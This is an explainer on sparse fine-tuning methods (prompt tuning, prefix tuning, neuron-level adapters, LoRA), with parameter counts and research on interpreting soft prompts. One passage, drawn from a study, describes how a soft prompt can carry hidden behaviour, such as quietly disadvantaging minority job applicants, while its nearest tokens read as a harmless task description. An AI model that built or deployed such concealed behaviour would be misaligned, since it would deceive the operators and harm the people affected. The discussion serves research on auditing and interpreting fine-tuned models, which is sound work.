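# Sparse fine-tuning: soft prompts, prefix tuning and neuron-level adapters, and the changes they leave in a model

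## How fine-tuning changes a model, and ways to change less of it

Fine-tuning further trains a neural network that already has general abilities. A language model first learns to predict each piece of text in a very large collection from the text before it. Developers then train it on a much smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions, keeps to a format or handles a particular subject. The model before this second round of training is called the base model. In full fine-tuning, every weight of the base model may change. Sparse fine-tuning is a loose family of methods that leave almost all of the base model unchanged and train only a few vectors in front of the input, a few vectors inside each layer, or the weights of a few selected units.

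Most current language models are transformers, and the methods differ mainly in which part of the transformer they act on.

### The parts of a transformer

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a table supplies a vector for each token, called its embedding. The length of these vectors and the number of layers that process them vary from model to model. For example, the smallest model in *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) has 6.7 billion weights, 32 layers, and vectors of 4,096 numbers (the model's width). Its configuration file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, gives a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 11,008 feed-forward neurons per layer. The model is old, but its shape is still common. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) lists the same depth and width for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

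Each token occupies one position in the sequence, and the model carries a vector at that position from the bottom layer to the top. A layer has two sub-layers, attention and feed-forward. In the arrangement LLaMA uses, each of them computes

$$\text{output} = F(\text{LNorm}(\text{input})) + \text{input},$$

where LNorm rescales the vector and $F$ is the sub-layer's own function. The "+ input" matters. No sub-layer replaces the vector; each one adds something to it, so that at any height the vector is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers below have contributed. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts it into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

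Attention is the only place where information passes from one position to another. Three weight matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score, a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the average of the values under those weights:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

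Here $d_k$ is the length of a key. Each layer of LLaMA runs 32 of these computations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has keys and values of 128 numbers, and a fourth matrix maps the heads' joined outputs back into the residual stream. The model encodes word order by rotating the queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. A position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so two of the methods below add material at the start of a sequence, where it can influence everything after it.

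The feed-forward sub-layer treats every position separately. In the plain version, which Prottasha, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *PEFT A2Z*, write as $\max(0, xW_1+b_1)W_2+b_2$, each hidden unit has one set of incoming weights and one set of outgoing weights. LLaMA uses a gated version with two incoming sets, and its output is a sum over neurons:

$$\text{FFN}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{11008} a_i\, d_i,\qquad a_i=\text{SiLU}(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x).$$

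SiLU is a smooth function similar to $\max(0,\cdot)$. The number $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, and the neuron adds $a_i d_i$ to the residual stream. A neuron here consists of three vectors, $g_i$, $u_i$ and $d_i$, with 12,288 weights in total. The feed-forward sub-layers hold about 4.3 billion of the model's 6.7 billion weights.

### Full fine-tuning and its cost

Training adjusts weights by gradient descent. The model assigns a probability to each correct next token in an example, the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, and the gradient records how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight. An optimizer then moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning repeats this with new data, starting from the base model's weights $\Phi_0$. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, state the objective for pairs of an input $x$ and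 a wanted output $y$:

$$\max_{\Phi}\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log P_{\Phi}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

The result is $\Phi_0+\Delta\Phi$. The term $\Delta\Phi$ is the weight difference, and after full fine-tuning it contains as many numbers as the model itself.

Storing a full fine-tuned copy of the model for each task was tolerable when models were small. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, takes up 350 GB, and Hu and colleagues calculate that copies for a hundred tasks would need about 35 TB. Their method stores one shared model and a 35 MB file per task, which reduces the total to 354 GB.

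Training also takes a lot of memory beyond the weights themselves. With Adam, a standard optimizer, every byte of trainable weights requires another byte for the gradient and two more for running averages (Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023, *Scaling Down to Scale Up*). Freezing weights saves those three extra bytes for each byte frozen. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, this cut the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB.

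There were other motives besides storage. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, list catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training, among the known risks of full fine-tuning, and they class it as hard to reverse. An operator who has overwritten the weights needs a saved copy to restore the base model, while one who has added vectors in a separate file can restore it by leaving that file out.

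### Where a small change can go

The simplest place to make a change is the input. Prompt tuning puts a short sequence of trained vectors, called a soft prompt, before the token embeddings and leaves all the model's weights frozen. Gradient descent sets these vectors directly, so they need not match the embedding of any word.

Prefix tuning adds keys and values to each attention layer, before those of the real text. Training sets these keys and values directly, whereas the frozen weights compute those of a soft prompt. In both methods, unchanged weights process the content positions (those of the real input and output tokens), and the trained vectors affect these positions only through attention.

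Other methods change only a small number of the model's weights. Before each training step, they multiply the gradient by a mask, a table with a one for each weight that may change and a zero for every other weight. The weights may be chosen by some measure of importance or at random, as in *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (Rios, Dognin and colleagues, 2025).

A neuron-level adapter selects whole neurons and either updates their weights or multiplies their activations by trained factors. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) updates the weights of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that are specific to languages such as Maltese.

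Researchers usually compare all these methods with two others that also train few parameters. One is the bottleneck adapter, a small two-layer network that sits after the attention and feed-forward sub-layers. It shortens the vector, applies a nonlinear function and expands it again. According to Lialin and colleagues, adapters can match full fine-tuning while training less than 4% of the model's parameters. They slow the model down, because the extra layers have to run in sequence with the others. Hu and colleagues timed GPT-2 medium on single inputs of 128 tokens and found that two kinds of adapter added 21% and 30% to the 19.8 milliseconds that the unmodified architecture took.

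LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids this delay. For a frozen weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, it trains two thin matrices, $B$ of size $d\times r$ and $A$ of size $r\times k$, and uses

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

apart from a constant scaling factor. The rank $r$ is small, often below ten. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model. Afterwards one can compute the sum once and store it in place of $W_0$, which is called merging, and the merged model runs as fast as the original. Subtracting $BA$ restores the old matrix. By 2023, as *S-LoRA* (2023) reports, people had made hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, and Rios and colleagues still call it the most popular method of its kind. It also performs well. When Lialin and colleagues compared 14 methods on T5 models of 0.7 to 11 billion parameters, LoRA and the original form of bottleneck adapter were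 the only ones that consistently reached the level of full fine-tuning with little adjustment of settings.

### A count on one model

In the LLaMA model with 6.7 billion weights, a soft prompt of 20 vectors has 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 parameters. A prefix of 20 positions has a key and a value at each position in each of the 32 layers, which takes 20 × 2 × 4,096 × 32, or about 5.2 million, parameters. One per cent of the neurons is 110 per layer, and each has 12,288 weights, for a total of about 43 million over 32 layers. LoRA at rank 8 uses two factors for each 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which together have 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 parameters. Applying it to only the query and value matrices in all 32 layers takes about 4.2 million parameters.

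| Method | Parameters trained | Base weights that can change | Share of the model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, 20 vectors | 81,920 | 0 | 0% |
| Prefix, 20 positions | 5.2 million | 0 | 0% |
| Neuron-level adapter, 1% of neurons | 43 million | 43 million | 0.6% |
| LoRA, rank 8, query and value, merged | 4.2 million | 1.07 billion | 16% |
| Full fine-tuning | 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 100% |

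These figures depend on the architecture. Llama 3 8B has the same width and depth, but each group of four query heads shares one set of keys and values, so the same 20-position prefix would have only 1.3 million parameters.

LoRA trains a tenth as many parameters as the neuron-level adapter but alters twenty-five times as many weights. This is because each entry of $BA$ is a sum of eight products, one for each column of $B$ and the matching row of $A$, and after training there is no reason for any of these sums to be exactly zero. The change to each matrix is therefore dense, affecting all 16.8 million entries, but low in rank, because only eight pairs of vectors determine it.

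### Few trained parameters, few changed weights, little changed behaviour

Papers on these methods often report a single "number of parameters", which Lialin and colleagues criticize because it can mean the number trained, the number changed, or the rank of the update. Their table of typical values lists the first two separately. LoRA trains 0.01% to 0.5% of the parameters and changes about 30%. In LLaMA, applying it to all four attention matrices would change 32%, and applying it to every matrix in the layers would change 96%. Intrinsic SAID, which steers the whole network through a small set of random directions, trains at most 0.1% and changes 100%. Diff pruning trains two numbers for every weight, or 200%, but then discards almost all of the update, so only 0.5% of the weights change.

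Which count matters depends on the purpose. The number of trained parameters largely determines the memory needed for optimization, while the number of changed weights determines how much of the base model stays unchanged. The size of the stored file need not depend on the number of changed weights. A merged LoRA update takes far more space as a list of altered weights than as a pair of factors. Counting changed weights also requires a tolerance and a number format, since rounding can erase a small change.

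Neither count measures how much the model's behavior changes. A soft prompt changes the output without changing any weights. Before LLaMA computes its token probabilities, it multiplies the final residual vector by 4,096 trained factors. Setting these factors to zero changes fewer than one weight in a million, but it makes the model useless because every token in the vocabulary becomes equally likely, whatever the input. Conversely, shuffling the 11,008 neurons of a layer, with each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights moved together, changes almost every entry in the three feed-forward matrices. The output stays the same apart from rounding, because the layer sums over the same neurons in a different order.

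These are constructed cases, and ordinary training produces neither. There is also a mathematical argument that sparsity should help. *SEAT* (2025), which presents a sparse method for teaching a model new facts, bounds how far one training step can move a layer's activations:

$$\|R_\ell(\theta')-R_\ell(\theta)\|\;\le\;\eta\,L_\ell\,\|M\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\|\;\le\;\eta\,L_\ell\,\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\|.$$

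$R_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $\eta$ the learning rate, $M$ the mask and $L_\ell$ a constant for how sensitive the layer is to the weights. Setting some entries of the gradient to zero cannot increase its norm, so the upper bound on how far a sparse step moves the activations is no higher than for a dense step. This result is correct but weak, because it compares worst cases. In an actual step, the effects of two weight changes on the activations may partly cancel, and a mask that blocks one of them can make the movement larger. The comparison also assumes equal learning rates, and a sparse run that needs a higher rate or more steps to learn its task loses the advantage. Ostermann and colleagues rate adaptation methods on how well they avoid affecting unrelated behaviour, and find the evidence mixed for adapters, soft prompts and LoRA.

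### Sparse drift

"Sparse drift" is a descriptive phrase, not an established term, for changes from the base model that are confined to few weights, neurons or positions. The training method may enforce this sparsity, or researchers may find it when they measure the model afterwards.

The phrase comes from Shang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, a paper on cryptography. They consider a customer who has approved a base model and wants proof that a supplier's fine-tuned version differs from it only in agreed ways, without seeing the weights. One of the agreements they formalize is a cap on the number of changed weights. With $\Delta = W^{*}-W_0$ for the weight difference in a block of the model, drift is sparse if

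$$\|\Delta\|_0\le k,$$

where $\|\Delta\|_0$ counts the non-zero entries. LoRA falls under a separate heading in their scheme, a cap on rank, which fits the count above.

Their informal usage is wider than the formula, because they also group prefixes and soft prompts with the sparse updates. Both methods add vectors at a few positions and leave every weight of the base model unchanged, so $\Delta$ is zero. The definition therefore has to include positions as well as weights and neurons.

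In 500 trials, Shang and Chen's proof system rejected every update that altered 500 weights under a policy that capped changes at 100. But they write that a model that complies with the policy may still produce harmful outputs, because small changes to the weights of a nonlinear network can have disproportionate effects.

Other authors use "drift" for changes in activations. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for example, fine-tunes a small Gemma model on four tasks and tracks "representational drift" in its residual stream. Activation drift is the difference between two models' internal activations on the same text, and it is separate from the difference in their weights. A soft prompt changes no weights but can still shift the activations at every content position that follows it.

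## Soft prompts: trained vectors at the input

A soft prompt goes in front of an input, as a written instruction would, but it can consist of any vectors, not only those that represent tokens in the vocabulary. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced prompt tuning, which trains soft prompts on labelled examples.

### How prompt tuning works

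Suppose the input has $n$ tokens and the model's width is $e$. The embedding table turns the input into a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $e$ columns. The soft prompt is another matrix, $S$, with $p$ rows and the same number of columns. Prompt tuning stacks $S$ on top of $X$ and passes the result, $[S;X]$, to the first layer, which treats its $p+n$ rows like the embeddings of $p+n$ tokens. The frozen weights $\theta$ then yield a probability for each token of the wanted output $y$, and the loss for one example is

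$$\mathcal{L}(S)=-\sum_{t}\log P_{\theta}(y_t\mid [S;X],\,y_{<t}).$$

Training updates only the $p\times e$ entries of $S$. Computing their gradient still requires a backward pass through every layer, because $S$ affects the output only through the frozen layers above it. Prompt tuning therefore saves optimizer memory but not the backward pass, and it can be slow. Lester and colleagues trained prompts for an 11-billion-parameter model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions with 9,427 training examples. On 16 of Google's TPU chips, a 100-vector prompt took almost four hours to come within 1% of its usual score, while a one-vector prompt took 21 minutes.

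A finished prompt of five vectors for that model contains 20,480 numbers, while a full copy of the weights takes up 42 GiB. One frozen model can also process a batch in which each example has a different prompt for a different task. Lester and colleagues used such batching to combine prompts for the same task. They trained five prompts per task, ran each example with all five in a single batch, and took the majority answer, which raised the average score on their benchmark from 90.5 for a single prompt to 91.3. One drawback is that each trained vector occupies a position in the input, so a prompt of 100 vectors lengthens every input as much as 100 tokens of text would.

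### Starting values and length

Lester and colleagues compared initializing $S$ with random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, with the embeddings of tokens sampled from the 5,000 most common, and with the embeddings of the answers the model was supposed to give, such as class labels. If a label spanned several tokens, they averaged its embeddings, and they filled any leftover rows with the embeddings of common tokens. Class labels worked best and random numbers worst, with large gaps on the smaller models and none on the largest.

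The experiments compared prompts of 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 vectors. Most models needed more than one vector to do well, but the largest gave strong results with a single vector of 4,096 numbers. Going beyond 20 vectors brought only marginal gains, and going beyond 100 seemed to hurt the larger models slightly.

### Scale and the pretraining objective

These experiments used T5, a family of Google models in five sizes from 77 million to 11 billion parameters. T5 has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output, and the soft prompt goes into the encoder only. The benchmark was SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks. On the small models, prompt tuning fell clearly short of full fine-tuning. The gap narrowed with size, and at 11 billion parameters prompt tuning matched even a strong baseline, full fine-tuning on all eight tasks together. Soft prompts also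 did far better than the worked examples in ordinary text then used to prompt GPT-3. A prompt-tuned T5 with 783 million parameters beat GPT-3 with 175 billion.

The success of prompt tuning depended a good deal on how the model had been pretrained. T5's original training removes spans of text from a passage, puts special marker tokens in the gaps, and has the model output the missing spans, each introduced by its marker. The model has therefore never produced ordinary text, and every output it learned from begins with a marker. Full fine-tuning easily removes this tendency, but a soft prompt often could not. On many tasks the middle-sized models scored 0% because they never produced a valid class label, and instead copied pieces of the input or returned nothing. Prompt tuning worked reliably at every size only after Lester and colleagues trained T5 to continue natural text for another 100,000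 steps, a tenth as many as in its original training. Without this extra training, only the largest and smallest of the five models worked well.

Current language models are trained to continue text from the start, so they no longer face this obstacle. The result still shows that a single vector can be enough when the frozen model can already produce the required behaviour, and that 100 vectors can fail when it cannot. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory, that some limits of prompting can be overcome only by changing the weights.

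### Prompt tuning and LoRA on current models

LoRA, the most popular method of its kind, has largely displaced prompt tuning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates prompt tuning as "niche" and weaker than LoRA on complex tasks. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) still counts it among four widely used methods, but cautions that it may underperform when training data are scarce. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) suggests that prompt tuning may be weaker because soft prompts do not directly adapt the feed-forward layers, where many researchers suspect that models store facts.

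The size of the gap on current models is much less certain, because the comparisons are so sensitive to settings. Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* points out that researchers who propose a new method may spend less time tuning the methods they compare it with, and that the choice of methods and benchmarks varies from paper to paper. It cites a study in which LoRA caught up with supposedly better methods once researchers tuned its learning rate.

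Using one learning rate for every method is easy to reproduce, but it may favour the methods it suits. It can work against soft prompts, which often need a high rate. Lester and colleagues used 0.3 for prompts and 0.001 for full fine-tuning. *PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) tests seven methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct over 27 datasets, with a default rate of 0.00005 for all of them. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (*Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, 2025) trained soft prompts on the same model with rates between 0.0008 and 0.008, which is 16 to 160 times as high.

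The ranking also depends on which resources an operator wants to save. Belanec and colleagues multiply each method's task score by penalties for trained parameters, computation and memory, and LoRA ranks first when they give the parameter count less weight. LoRA is therefore the safer default, but measuring how far prompt tuning lags behind it on a given task requires tuning both.

*A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) lists dependence on model scale, computational cost and explainability among the method's unsolved problems. Explainability is a problem even though a soft prompt takes the place of an instruction and has the same format as a sequence of embedded words, which makes it natural to try to translate it into English.

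### Looking up the nearest words

The obvious way to read a soft prompt is to replace each trained vector $s_i$ with the token whose embedding $E_v$ points in the most similar direction:

$$v_i=\arg\max_{v}\ \frac{s_i\cdot E_v}{\|s_i\|\,\|E_v\|}.$$

Lester and colleagues looked at the five tokens nearest to each trained vector and found some meaning in single vectors. The five tokens often formed a tight cluster, such as several forms of "technology", whereas the neighbours of a random vector did not. Class labels tended to appear among the neighbours, even when the prompt had started from random numbers. Prompts for BoolQ, where about a fifth of the questions concern nature or science, had many neighbours like "science" and "engineering". However, the tokens made little sense when read in sequence.

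Other soft prompts yield even less. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), a researcher's blog post, describes a prompt of four vectors that made Google's Gemma 3 4B answer concisely. Its nearest tokens were "London" and three words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean, all with a cosine similarity of about 0.09, which is close to none. A random vector would have a nearest neighbour at roughly the same similarity if the embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, given the model's width of 2,560 and vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens.

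In *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) found that soft prompts occupy regions of the embedding space separate from those that contain natural language, and they caution against reading soft prompts as text. Each vector has a nearest token, but that token may be far away. Putting the nearest tokens in front of the input in place of the vectors directly tests whether the tokens account for the behaviour. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* that this substitution removes the whole gain from training.

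### Working prompts next to unrelated text

One might hope that the lookup is at least trustworthy when it does produce a sensible sentence. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that it is not. They picked a target text $T$ unrelated to the task and trained the soft prompt to solve the task while staying close to the embeddings of that text:

$$\mathcal{L}'(S)=\mathcal{L}(S)+\gamma\,\frac{\|S-E(T)\|^2}{p},\qquad \gamma=0.01.$$

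They used 62 target texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large text collection. The model was a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The five classification tasks, which later studies have reused, were SST-2 (whether a film review is positive or negative), SST-5 (the same with five grades), AGNews (which of four topics a news story covers), Subj (whether a sentence is subjective or objective) and TREC (what kind of answer a question calls for). The table gives averages over all targets, with three training runs for each.

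| Task | Accuracy, ordinary soft prompt | Accuracy, soft prompt held near unrelated text | Word overlap of nearest tokens with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| SST-5 | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| AGNews | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subj | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| TREC | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

In one case, the tokens nearest to the trained vectors spelled out, word for word, an instruction to combine two facts and write down the conclusion, yet the prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy. Keeping the vectors close to a true description of the task did not reduce the average loss of accuracy, which was about 1.5%, the same as for irrelevant text. The loss shrank as models grew, from 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% for the largest. Only very short prompts were hard to match to a chosen text. With four vectors, the overlap stayed below 60%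 when the prompt also had to solve the task.

Khashabi and colleagues explain this with geometry. Each token is the nearest neighbour of infinitely many vectors in the region around it. The lookup maps all of them to that token, but a deep network can respond to them very differently. The trained vector's effect therefore comes from its small displacement from the word's vector, which the lookup discards.

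The experiment proves that such prompts exist, but not that ordinary training produces them, since Khashabi and colleagues started from the target text and penalized every departure from it. The existence of such prompts is enough to raise a security concern. Their example is a supplier whose soft prompt ranks job applicants and quietly disadvantages a minority group, while its nearest tokens read as a harmless description of the job.

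### Getting the model to describe its own prompt

Ramati and colleagues tried a different route. Their method, InSPEcT, ignores the vocabulary and uses the frozen model as the reader:

1. Run the model on the soft prompt and record the hidden vectors at some layer.
2. Start a second run on a text that lists a few descriptions of other tasks, each with its labels, followed by one placeholder token for every vector in the soft prompt.
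3. At a chosen layer of the second run, overwrite the placeholders' hidden vectors with the recorded ones, and let the model continue the text.

If the recorded vectors carry a representation of the task, the continuation should be one more task description. Ramati and colleagues trained 12 prompts of 7 to 56 vectors for each task, on Llama models of 7, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They scored each description by the share of class labels it contained and by its word overlap with reference descriptions. The best descriptions contained every label and reached an overlap of 0.8 to 0.9. For AGNews, one result was "Sports? Technology? Business? World?" The examples in the second run mainly supply the format, since the method still produced relevant labels without any examples, though in untidier text.

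Descriptions improved as the soft prompts became longer and more accurate. The descriptions could also reveal faults in the prompts. On SST-5, where accuracy was only 50 to 60%, many descriptions mentioned "good", "bad" and "neutral" but left out the extreme grades. With the prompts described this way, the model labelled half of the "terrible" reviews "bad".

In a further experiment, Ramati and colleagues trained ten soft prompts on SNLI, a dataset in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Certain words in SNLI tend to occur with certain answers, and a model can use them as a shortcut. In the second run, the researchers asked the model which features the classification relied on. The model tended to over-predict the answer associated with one of these words when the word appeared in its reply, whereas the bias was centred on zero when no such word appeared. By a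 sign test, the probability of such a difference arising by chance was about 3 in 100 billion.

So the descriptions carry information about behaviour, including behaviour that the official task description omits. This evidence is correlational, and Ramati and colleagues say that a causal analysis remains to be done. They also tried a few of the elicited descriptions as prompts. Accuracy fell from 90% to 75% on SST-2, from 96% to 62% on Subj and from 95% to 8.4% on AGNews, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four topics. The AGNews description correctly identified the subject of the task, but it was only a list of topics, one of them not in the dataset, with no instruction to choose among them.

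The method is also hard to apply to a prompt of unknown purpose. The outcome depends heavily on which two layers are chosen, and a 32-layer model has 1,024 possible pairs. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) report in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* that most pairs give nonsense. They chose a pair by scoring the output against correct descriptions, which someone inspecting an unknown prompt would not have.

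The post on Gemma also tried the simpler method of asking the model what a soft prompt meant. Its soft prompts imitated the effect of a known instruction, such as "Be concise." Prepending the soft prompt closed 97% of the gap between the model's output probabilities with and without the instruction. When asked what the start of the message meant, the model gave muddled answers, one of which mentioned conciseness. A soft prompt that made the model respond in Spanish produced descriptions in Spanish.

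Training the same vectors inside a sentence, as in "Be ___." or "You should ___.", changed this. The new prompt closed 99% of the gap, and the model now described it as "Be concise." This text can cause the behaviour, because the researcher had derived the behaviour from it. To see whether the vectors also act like the text inside the model, the post compares them using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few directions that people can often interpret. In a middle layer, the written instruction activated 532 of these directions. The prepended prompt shared 5 of them and the framed prompt shared 36, a clear improvement but still only 7%, even though both prompts reproduce the instruction's effect almost perfectly. The result is a promising lead, but it comes from only a few targets and one small model.

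### Training for readability

One can also try to train a readable prompt instead of deciphering a finished one. Patel and colleagues split readability into two requirements. A prompt is faithful if its nearest tokens have the same effect as the prompt itself, and scrutable if a person can understand those tokens. They measured scrutability by perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns a text high probability, as it does for ordinary prose.

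Allowing only real tokens guarantees faithfulness but makes the search harder. One such method, PEZ, projects the vectors to their nearest tokens at every training step. On BoolQ with the smallest T5, Patel and colleagues got 38% accuracy from PEZ and 62% from an ordinary soft prompt. This comparison is weak evidence about the methods, because 62.2% of the answers in the BoolQ validation set are "yes" and 37.8% are "no". A prompt that made the model always answer "yes" would score 62%, and one that made it always answer "no" would score 38%.

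Patel and colleagues' results with RLPrompt are more informative. RLPrompt uses reinforcement learning to search for a sequence of tokens that works well as a prompt, and they added a reward for low perplexity. In tests with a small GPT-2 model on SST-2, the added reward lowered accuracy from 81% to 71% with five-token prompts and from 78% to 69% with fifteen-token prompts. The prompts hardly became clearer. A sample five-token prompt was "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" without the added reward and "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely" with it. One fifteen-token prompt repeated "Manager" for most of its length, which is predictable and therefore has low perplexity.

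In these cases the text causes the behaviour, since it is all that the experimenters added to the input. But reading the text doesn't explain the behaviour, because the effect of "Buffer Response Pattern Cache" on the model is unrelated to its meaning in English. The loss in accuracy was measured for prompts made of real tokens on small, old models, and it might be different for soft prompts on larger ones.

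### A trained translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues treated the problem as translation and trained a model for it. They needed pairs of soft prompts and descriptions, so they first trained soft prompts of 20 vectors for thousands of tasks on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One collection had 5,500 synthetic classification tasks with five related labels each, such as "star, comet, galaxy, planet, nebula". The other had 635 varied language tasks with written instructions, and they kept 96 of these tasks for testing. They then fine-tuned two copies of the same Llama model with LoRA, one per collection, to take a soft prompt as input and write out the task's labels or instruction.

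On new classification tasks, the translator recovered 80% of the labels on average, while InSPEcT recovered none. It recovered labels even from soft prompts that worked badly. With one prompt for distinguishing "pity", "empathy", "compassion", "mercy" and "sorrow", the model was right only 41% of the time, yet the translation listed all five words. Kongsomjit and colleagues suggest that such a prompt may encode the right instructions and that the model fails to follow them. Either way, an accurate translation is not evidence that the prompt does what the translation says.

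Kongsomjit and colleagues tested the translations by using them as prompts on the 96 test tasks. They scored the results with ROUGE-L, which measures how much the wording of the model's output overlaps with the correct answer, from 0 to 1. The soft prompts averaged 0.70 and their translations 0.22, about 32% of the soft prompts' score, compared with 13% for InSPEcT's texts. To get 0.22, they sampled ten translations and kept the one that did best on training examples; without this selection, the translator scored 0.18. About 84% of the selected translations did at least as well as a generic prompt with no information about the task. The translations also worked on a different model, GPT-4o mini, which is good evidence that their effect comes from their meaning as ordinary language.

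Even the original instructions, written by people, scored only about 0.24 on the training tasks, so the translator is not the main cause of the low score. Most of the soft prompt's advantage must come from something the task description doesn't contain, perhaps the exact form of the expected answers or regularities in the data that no one wrote down.

The translator also makes mistakes with no sign of uncertainty. It rendered a prompt for grading film reviews on SST-5 as an instruction to sort sentences into invitations, calls for retweets and other information. Its training targets were always task descriptions, so it learned to report what a prompt is for. The training data had no examples of how a prompt solves its task, or of a prompt that also does something else. Given the applicant-ranking prompt that Khashabi and colleagues imagined, it would most likely produce a fluent instruction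 to rank applicants.

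## Prefix tuning: trained keys and values in every layer

*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) introduced the method of training keys and values directly in every layer, instead of having the frozen weights compute them from a soft prompt.

### The recurrence and the prefix matrix

Let $h_i$ be the keys and values of all layers at position $i$, joined into one long vector. A transformer with frozen weights $\phi$ normally computes $h_i$ from the token $z_i$ and the activations at earlier positions. Prefix tuning makes an exception for the set of prefix positions, $\mathsf{P}_{\text{idx}}$:

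$$h_i=\begin{cases}P_\theta[i,:] & \text{if } i\in \mathsf{P}_{\text{idx}},\\ \text{LM}_\phi(z_i,\,h_{<i}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The matrix $P_\theta$ has one row for each prefix position and as many columns as $h_i$ has entries. Training minimizes the same loss as full fine-tuning but keeps $\phi$ fixed. The content positions come after the prefix, so their activations depend on $P_\theta$. For encoder-decoder models, Li and Liang trained a separate prefix for each part.

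GPT-2 medium, one of the models Li and Liang used, has 24 layers with keys and values of 1,024 numbers each, so each row of $P_\theta$ has 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 49,152 entries. Five rows have about 246,000, which is consistent with the 250,000 parameters they report for two tasks. A soft prompt for the same model has only 1,024 parameters per position.

In a model where no position attends to later ones, a prefix can reproduce any soft prompt of the same length. The soft prompt comes before the input, so its keys and values are the same for every input and can be computed once and copied into $P_\theta$. A soft prompt cannot reproduce most prefixes. A prefix here has 48 times as many free numbers per position, and most settings of them give keys and values that the frozen layers would never produce from vectors at the input. The prefix still acts only through attention, which limits what it can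 do.

### Generating the prefix from a smaller matrix

Training $P_\theta$ directly worked poorly. Li and Liang found the optimization unstable and very sensitive to the learning rate and starting values, with slightly worse final performance. They therefore trained a narrower matrix $P'_\theta$, with the same number of rows but only 512 columns (800 for summarization), together with a feed-forward network that expands each row to full length:

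$$P_\theta[i,:]=\text{MLP}_\theta(P'_\theta[i,:]).$$

After training, they kept only $P_\theta$ and discarded the network and the narrow matrix. The network can be far larger than the prefix. A final layer with 512 inputs and 49,152 outputs would alone have 25 million weights, a hundred times as many as a five-row prefix and about 7% of GPT-2 medium. The 0.1% of parameters usually quoted for prefix tuning is the share an operator has to store, and training may involve many more parameters.

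Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Prefix-Tuning*, offer an explanation for why the detour helps. With the network in place, the key and the value at a prefix position are both functions of one short vector:

$$p_i^K=\sigma_1(p'_i),\qquad p_i^V=\sigma_2(p'_i).$$

Without a shared source, the prefix keys and values are independent. Le and colleagues analyse one row of one attention head as a mixture of experts, a model that averages several sub-models with weights that depend on the input. Each prefix position adds an expert, whose output comes from the value and whose weight comes from the key. They bound the error in estimating the prefix from $n$ noisy examples. With independent keys and values, the error may shrink as slowly as $1/\log n$. With a shared source, it shrinks like $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, or like $(\log n/n)^{1/4}$ where the fitted model uses several experts in place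 of one true expert. Halving an error of $1/\log n$ requires squaring the number of examples, whereas halving $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ requires a little more than four times as many.

This comparison assumes that the data come from a prefix with shared structure. It also concerns the number of examples, not the behaviour of gradient descent, so it does not directly explain the instability that Li and Liang saw. The experiments by Le and colleagues support the practice better. On XSUM, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries, prefix tuning reached a ROUGE-L of 34.36 out of 100 with the network and 29.89 without it. On five image-classification datasets, they also fed one trained vector to both the frozen key matrix and the frozen value matrix, with no network. This also clearly beat independent vectors, which suggests that sharing helps even without the network's extra capacity.

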